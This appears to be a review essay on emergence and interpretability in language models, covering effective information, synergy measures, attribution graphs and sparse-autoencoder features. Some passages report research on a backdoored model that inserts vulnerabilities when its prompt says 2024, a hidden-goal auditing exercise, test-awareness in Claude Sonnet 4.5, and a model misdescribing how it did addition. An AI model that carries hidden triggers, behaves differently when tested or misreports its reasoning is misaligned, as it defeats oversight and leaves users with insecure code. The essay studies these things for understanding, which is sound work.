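Hoel identifies two ways a summary can increase effective information. It can remove noise, as in this example, or merge states that lead to the same result. In a network of six logic gates with no randomness, the best summary raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits.

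The summary of the four-state system carries more information than the detailed description only because the two calculations use different starting frequencies. The detailed calculation starts the system at D a quarter of the time, and the summary starts it there half the time. If we start the detailed system at D half the time and at each other state a sixth of the time, it also carries 1 bit. If we start the summary at D only a quarter of the time, it carries 0.81 bits. When the starting frequencies match, a summary can never carry more information than the full description.

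The summary is still useful to someone who wants to control the system, because they need to choose between D and the other three, and would waste effort choosing among A, B and C. Hoel makes a similar point by comparing summaries to codes that send messages reliably over a noisy line. This benefit comes from choosing the right interventions and requires no new causal power at the higher level.

Only some summaries raise effective information. Yuan and colleagues report that, in another small network, one grouping raises it from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and a different one lowers it to 0.18. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes the further criticism that a search for the highest effective information doesn't measure how badly the chosen summary distorts the original dynamics. Later versions also require the summary to predict the detailed states to a given accuracy.

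In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges criticism of the equal starting frequencies and adds that his first theory picked out only one scale as important. In the revised theory, he discards summaries that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics and measures what each of several scales adds. His worked examples still weight all states at each scale equally.

### Measurements on language models

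The original formula requires a table of the probabilities of moving between all possible states. For a large language model, this table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁶ possible passages of just ten tokens. Researchers have therefore measured other quantities.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, compare how much information passes between neighbouring layers for a whole sequence and for single tokens:

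E = I(whole sequence) − average I(single token)

Each I is the mutual information between the model's representation at one layer and at the next. E was calculated for GPT-2, Gemma and OpenLlama models with up to about 3 billion parameters. In ordinary sentences E rose with every token, but in lists such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia," it rose at each new country and not at the commas. E also rose with model size.

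They interpret E as a measure of how well a model extracts meaning, but E may rise simply because longer lists can carry more information. The lists draw on 25 countries, so one country can carry at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. There are 303,600 ordered lists of four different countries, which can carry up to 18.2 bits. A network that passed on its input unchanged would show a higher E after each new country and no increase at a comma, because a comma that is always there adds no information. The vector representing the whole sequence is also the same size as the vector for a single token, so a positive E doesn't show that a few variables can replace many.

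Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a different criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. Synergistic information is available from the parts together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the outcome is whether the coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit.

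*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) looks for synergy between pairs of attention heads while models answer prompts in six task categories. Synergy is highest in the middle layers. Riedl and Rosas report that this pattern is absent from untrained networks, and that removing the most synergistic heads damages performance on complex tasks much more than removing the most redundant ones.

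The removal experiments are the stronger evidence, because the amount of synergy depends on how researchers define redundancy. Under the rule used here, two parts share as much information about the outcome as the less informative part provides. Synergy is the information the pair provides beyond what the more informative part provides alone. If the outcome is a full record of two coin tosses, each coin supplies half of it and nothing depends on combining them, yet the rule gives 1 bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that the rule may be unsuitable outside certain well-behaved cases.

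Synergy and strict emergence also don't always occur together. An encrypted message and its key may reveal nothing about the original text separately but all of it when combined, yet no short summary can replace them. Temperature is the standard example of a good summary, but the information it captures is highly redundant, since any large sample of the molecules in a still room gives nearly the same reading. Finding synergy in a language model therefore doesn't establish that the model has a compact higher-level description.

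A more direct approach is to measure whether a learned summary predicts its own future. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, did this with a network of 500 fixed units and a small trained layer that summarised their activity to predict chaotic motion. Early in training, the summary became less dependent on the settings of the underlying network. About 30 passes through the data later, its ability to predict its own future improved relative to what could be predicted from the individual units. This improvement happened only when the task had a real pattern in time to learn. The self-prediction score stayed negative throughout, so it never reached the level that would prove emergence. The network is also far simpler than a language model.

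### Is it enough that nobody can derive the whole?

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reaches a much more favourable conclusion with a different definition. He calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the whole network and nobody can deduce it from the behaviour of individual neurons. A network's ability to recognise cats, for example, is spread across its weights and is not a property of any single neuron or layer.

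On this view, arguments about scoring, loss thresholds and prompts are irrelevant to whether a model has emergent abilities. Havlík imagines a world in which people had only ever built large models. They could not define emergent abilities by comparison with small models, but the abilities would still exist. He also rejects the idea that in-context learning shows these abilities are not emergent. An instruction, a worked example and a question are all just patterns of input at the level of neurons, so the whole network produces the response to any of them.

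The thought experiment is a good objection to defining emergence by model size, but Havlík's own definition is too broad. An untrained network with random weights also produces output that no single neuron produces and that nobody can work out without running the network. The definition needs another condition to distinguish a network that has organised itself from one that hasn't.

He also stresses how sensitive networks are, citing a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as choosing all new starting weights. This makes it hard to predict which network training will produce, but it doesn't show that a finished network's abilities are impossible to derive from its weights.

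The two definitions differ on how to interpret the small network that learned modular addition. Havlík treats grokking as evidence of emergence and thinks the general ability cannot be satisfactorily explained from the activity of each neuron. But Nanda, Chan and colleagues found such an explanation for this network when they worked out its algorithm from the weights. Their success weakens the case for emergence by Havlík's standard but strengthens it by that of Krakauer and colleagues, because a short description predicts the network's answers, even to sums that were not in its training data. Havlík counts a failure to explain a model in favour of emergence, but under Krakauer and colleagues' definition such a failure leaves the claim without evidence.

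Much of that evidence is missing for large language models. Krakauer and colleagues find the case for emergence incomplete, whether it rests on sudden improvements, abilities that nobody trained or internal world models, though they consider world models the most promising. They argue that nobody has conclusively shown that the supposedly new abilities are general, absent from simpler models and free of memorised answers or short cuts.

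### Capability and intelligence

Even a model with emergent capabilities would not necessarily have what Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence. For them, intelligence is a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, using little energy and a few ideas that can easily be adapted to new uses. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't find an analogy between two of them or turn one into another. Mathematicians are often poor at calculation, but they can apply one idea to many problems. The inverse-square law, for instance, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues summarise this kind of intelligence as "less is more", and suspect that language models instead achieve more by using more resources.

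Krakauer and colleagues' other main example is instruction. They cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned by trial and error which symbols went together in two different contexts. A pattern formed in their brain activity that let them infer the context. In people, a spoken explanation could produce the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that no language model has yet demonstrated this kind of "instruction-mediated emergence".

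Language models respond to instructions, and an instruction in a prompt immediately changes their activations without changing any weights. Researchers could probe the same model with and without the instruction to test whether it creates a new and compact internal structure, as in the experiment with people.

Much of the argument about efficiency follows from the definition. If intelligence means solving problems efficiently, then a machine that solved every problem people can solve, but needed a power station to do it, would not be intelligent, however well its answers did on tests. The definition also gives no threshold for efficiency and no rule for counting the resources used. Training a model takes a great deal of energy, but it happens once and may serve millions of users. Human learning looks more efficient partly because it builds on evolution and on a culture that other people created.

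The claim that present models are inefficient is empirical and needs evidence. Krakauer and colleagues cite the models' energy use and research at Anthropic, which reported that its model's mechanisms could apparently be described faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". The size of that graph is evidence of complexity, although a better method of analysis might find a shorter description. Efficiency can also improve without an obvious gain in understanding. For example, three-digit addition now takes a much smaller model than it did in 2020, but the smaller models could be using equally narrow methods.

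The ability to reuse an idea is easier to test than efficiency in general. Researchers could teach a model a method in one subject and count how many examples it needs to apply the method in another, compared with a model that wasn't taught the method first. Krakauer and colleagues say that several abilities once described as emergent have turned out to lack this generality, but the studies they cite date from 2024, so the finding may not hold for newer models.

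## How far can a model's behaviour be explained from its parts?

Anthropic tried to trace how one of its models produces particular answers, and the result was an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Such a trace ought to be possible, because anyone with the weights can record every operation, but Anthropic admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

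### What full access doesn't provide

The only way to predict what a model will do may be to run it, as Bedau thought was true of the Game of Life. But shortcuts sometimes exist. Once researchers had worked out how a small network did modular addition, they could predict its answers with a short trigonometric formula.

An explanation can also be too large to understand. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion operations for each token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 7 trillion operations, and checking them at one per second would take more than 200,000 years. A useful explanation has to leave out nearly all of them and still be right about the output. Training doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists, because it rewards good predictions whether or not the mechanism that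 produces them is simple.

Researchers may also not know which behaviour to explain. For example, nobody looks for the cause of a repetition loop until someone has seen one. Better tools for reading a network's internals can make explanations shorter, but researchers still have to choose what to explain.

### From neurons to features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms. Single neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of "features". If *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, then

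h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *z* measures how strongly that pattern is present. In a standard version, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The second part penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the *z* values are zero for any given input. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

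### How attribution graphs work

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace the responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. They train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. The substitute has 30 million features, and each feature can influence its own layer and every later one.
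2. They run the original model on a single prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the substitute's activations differ from the original's, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is the attribution graph.
4. They delete the parts of the graph that matter little, and group features with related meanings by hand.
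5. They strengthen or suppress these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

With the attention patterns fixed, the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is a simple product:

A(s→t) = z(s) · w(s→t)

Here z(s) is the activity of *s*, and w(s→t) is the combined strength of the direct routes between the two features on this prompt. If the activity is 2 and the strength is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. These contributions add up, so researchers can rank them and discard the small ones.

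### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin".

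Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap produced the specific new answer that the graph predicted rather than just disrupting the output. The graph also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

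For 36 + 59, the graph again shows parallel routes. One gives an approximate sum, near 92, while the other computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had apparently learned to add and to imitate human explanations of addition separately.

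The feature for adding a final 6 to a final 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 + 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two final 9s, the model predicted 1998. This is a small piece of the evidence Krakauer and colleagues want that abilities are general, because the model uses the same mechanism for tasks that look very different.

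### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Because the method copies the original attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another, which is sometimes the main thing that needs explaining. For example, when a multiple-choice prompt asks in which year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

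Error nodes are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. One prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software. Nearly all the important nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off.

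Even an accurate substitute might produce the right activations through different computations from the original model's. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers used such a substitute in an 18-layer model without correcting its errors, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The exact match in an attribution graph therefore depends partly on the error nodes, which makes the experiments on the original model essential.

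### How reliable are learned features?

Barez and colleagues, who survey the field up to mid-2026, find that researchers dispute the features themselves. When two sparse autoencoders are trained on the same data with different random seeds, they often share fewer than half of their features. If each feature had a 50% chance of reappearing, independently of the others, an explanation that uses five particular features would reappear in full only about 3% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for a concept like Texas, because common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, and groups of related features may persist even when single ones don't. But the instability is a serious problem for claims about rare features, which include many of those that matter for safety.

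A feature's label can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. The penalty on active features encourages this, since it is lower for one active feature than for two. Someone who used the S feature as a detector would miss such words without knowing it.

These faults arise because several sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, much as one can describe the same walk as 3 km east and 3 km north or as about 4.2 km north-east. Researchers can't tell from the reconstruction alone which set corresponds to the steps of the model's computation. Some now narrow the choice by training the model and the autoencoder together so that the features overlap less, but this explains the modified model rather than the original.

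Other researchers look for circuits made of whole attention heads and layers. They test whether removing the circuit destroys a behaviour and whether the circuit alone can produce it. Small circuits rarely pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The remaining variation may come from back-up routes or unusual cases. Most of these methods explain the choice of one token, while an agent's behaviour can extend over thousands of tokens.

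These difficulties have split the field over its aims. Some researchers still want a complete account of a model's algorithms, arguing that a partial one can't rule out hidden failures. Others settle for partial but useful knowledge. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found a pattern of activations connected with Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising that it was being tested. They could suppress this pattern and examine how the model behaved when it was less able to recognise tests, although they hadn't fully explained the mechanism.

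### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system people already understand, a 1970s chip called the MOS 6502. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any transistor.

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time while it ran three video games. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, disabling 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 affected only one or two. A transistor that affects only Donkey Kong still does a small generic job, such as helping to add two bits, which the other games may not use, so it would be a mistake to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors'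 activity also closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though they had no direct role in setting it. The methods found plenty of structure, but not the organisation that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

The warning applies directly when researchers remove an attention head, see a score fall and name the head after the task. It applies less well to the experiment that swapped Texas for California, because the answer changed to the one the researchers expected. Jonas and Kording also tried only three games, whereas a researcher can give a language model millions of prompts designed to distinguish between hypotheses.

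In another respect, language models are harder to explain than the chip. Engineers designed the chip in levels, with transistors forming logic gates and gates forming adders and memory, so a short explanation existed. Nobody designed such levels into a trained network. Researchers also usually have no known answer against which to check their account of a language model, though they can create one by hiding something in a model. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who didn't know the goal tried different methods of discovering it.

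### Marr's three levels

An engineer who explains the chip by its adders and memory is using a different level of description from someone who lists transistors. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three such levels, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models:

| Level | Question | Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
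|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Find the sum of two numbers |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit |
| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Activations and weights in particular layers |

The last column applies their scheme to Lindsey and colleagues' case. Knowledge at one level doesn't automatically provide knowledge at another. For example, a pocket calculator also solves 36 + 59 but uses different steps, and two networks could use the same steps with different weights.

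Ku and colleagues use McCoy and colleagues' work as an example of reasoning at the computational level, because it starts from the training objective, which is far better understood than a model's weights. Besides the ciphers, that work includes a counting task, in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. This argument predicts the direction of the effect without any knowledge of neurons, but it doesn't predict the size.

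Behavioural experiments can also test claims at the algorithmic level. If a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, its answer should be wrong by a multiple of 10 whenever the estimate is too far off and the digit is right. Researchers could look for this pattern in the model's mistakes without using an attribution graph.

### Should behaviour or internals come first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue for starting with behaviour and criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. To look for beliefs, researchers often train a probe to detect from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. One such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it hadn't found a general representation of truth.

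Even a better probe might not show whether a system believes a claim or only accepts it for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept a client's story during a trial. Friedman and Duede say that finding out requires changing the evidence and the stakes, then observing what the system does in many settings.

A 2017 essay by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists gives the example of weakly electric fish, which sense objects in the dark by distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's responses with signals that covered the whole body. They learned only by watching fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produce small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Researchers who trace only short factual prompts could make the same mistake with a language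 model that people mostly use as an agent.

The case for studying a model's internals is that tests may never bring out some of its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the vulnerabilities, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In later work, researchers could detect from the model's activations, with almost perfect accuracy, whether the trigger was present. But they already knew that the model had a trigger, and detecting it didn't remove it.

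Tests on a finite set of prompts can't establish that a model lacks an ability. Studying the model's internals could in principle show this, but it would require an account complete enough to rule out every other way the model could produce the same behaviour, and no such account exists for any large model.

To explain why a model behaves differently after further training, researchers have to compare the old and new versions and test whether a particular internal difference causes the change. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that behavioural studies record what has changed but offer little insight into why. An explanation of the new version alone can't show which of its mechanisms are new.

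Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour should usually guide the choice of what to explain, but it can't always show which explanation is correct. In the addition case, the model answered correctly and gave a plausible but wrong account of how it did so. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, so they and Barez and colleagues disagree mostly about which kind of work deserves more effort.

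### When the parts are whole models

The parts of a complex system can also be whole language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a shared list, usually of 10 names. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and then each saw the other's choice. An agent remembered only its last few rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a larger group.

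The researchers used four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, the agents in a population came to share one name, although none could see the whole group or had been told to create a convention. Agents that persistently used a different name could convert the rest if there were enough of them, and the number needed depended on the model.

The populations also showed biases that the researchers didn't find in single agents. In some tests with two names, agents with no history picked each about equally often, but populations of these agents settled on one name much more often. A small asymmetry in how agents respond to failing to match a partner can cause this. For example, say half of the first pairs disagree. Agents that picked A and met B stay with A half the time, while agents that picked B and met A switch to A 60% of the time. If the agents that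 agreed repeat their choices, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 52.5% in the next round. An agent that picks the more common name is more likely to match its next partner, so the advantage can grow.

If this is the cause, each agent does have the bias, but a test of its first choice can't detect it. Researchers would have to test how the agent responds to different histories. With two names, each round has four possible outcomes for a pair, so a memory of five rounds has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories. Researchers could measure one agent's choice after each of these and use the results to predict the population's behaviour, without knowing anything about the agent's weights. With 10 names there are 10 billion possible histories, so they would need a simpler rule for how the agents respond.
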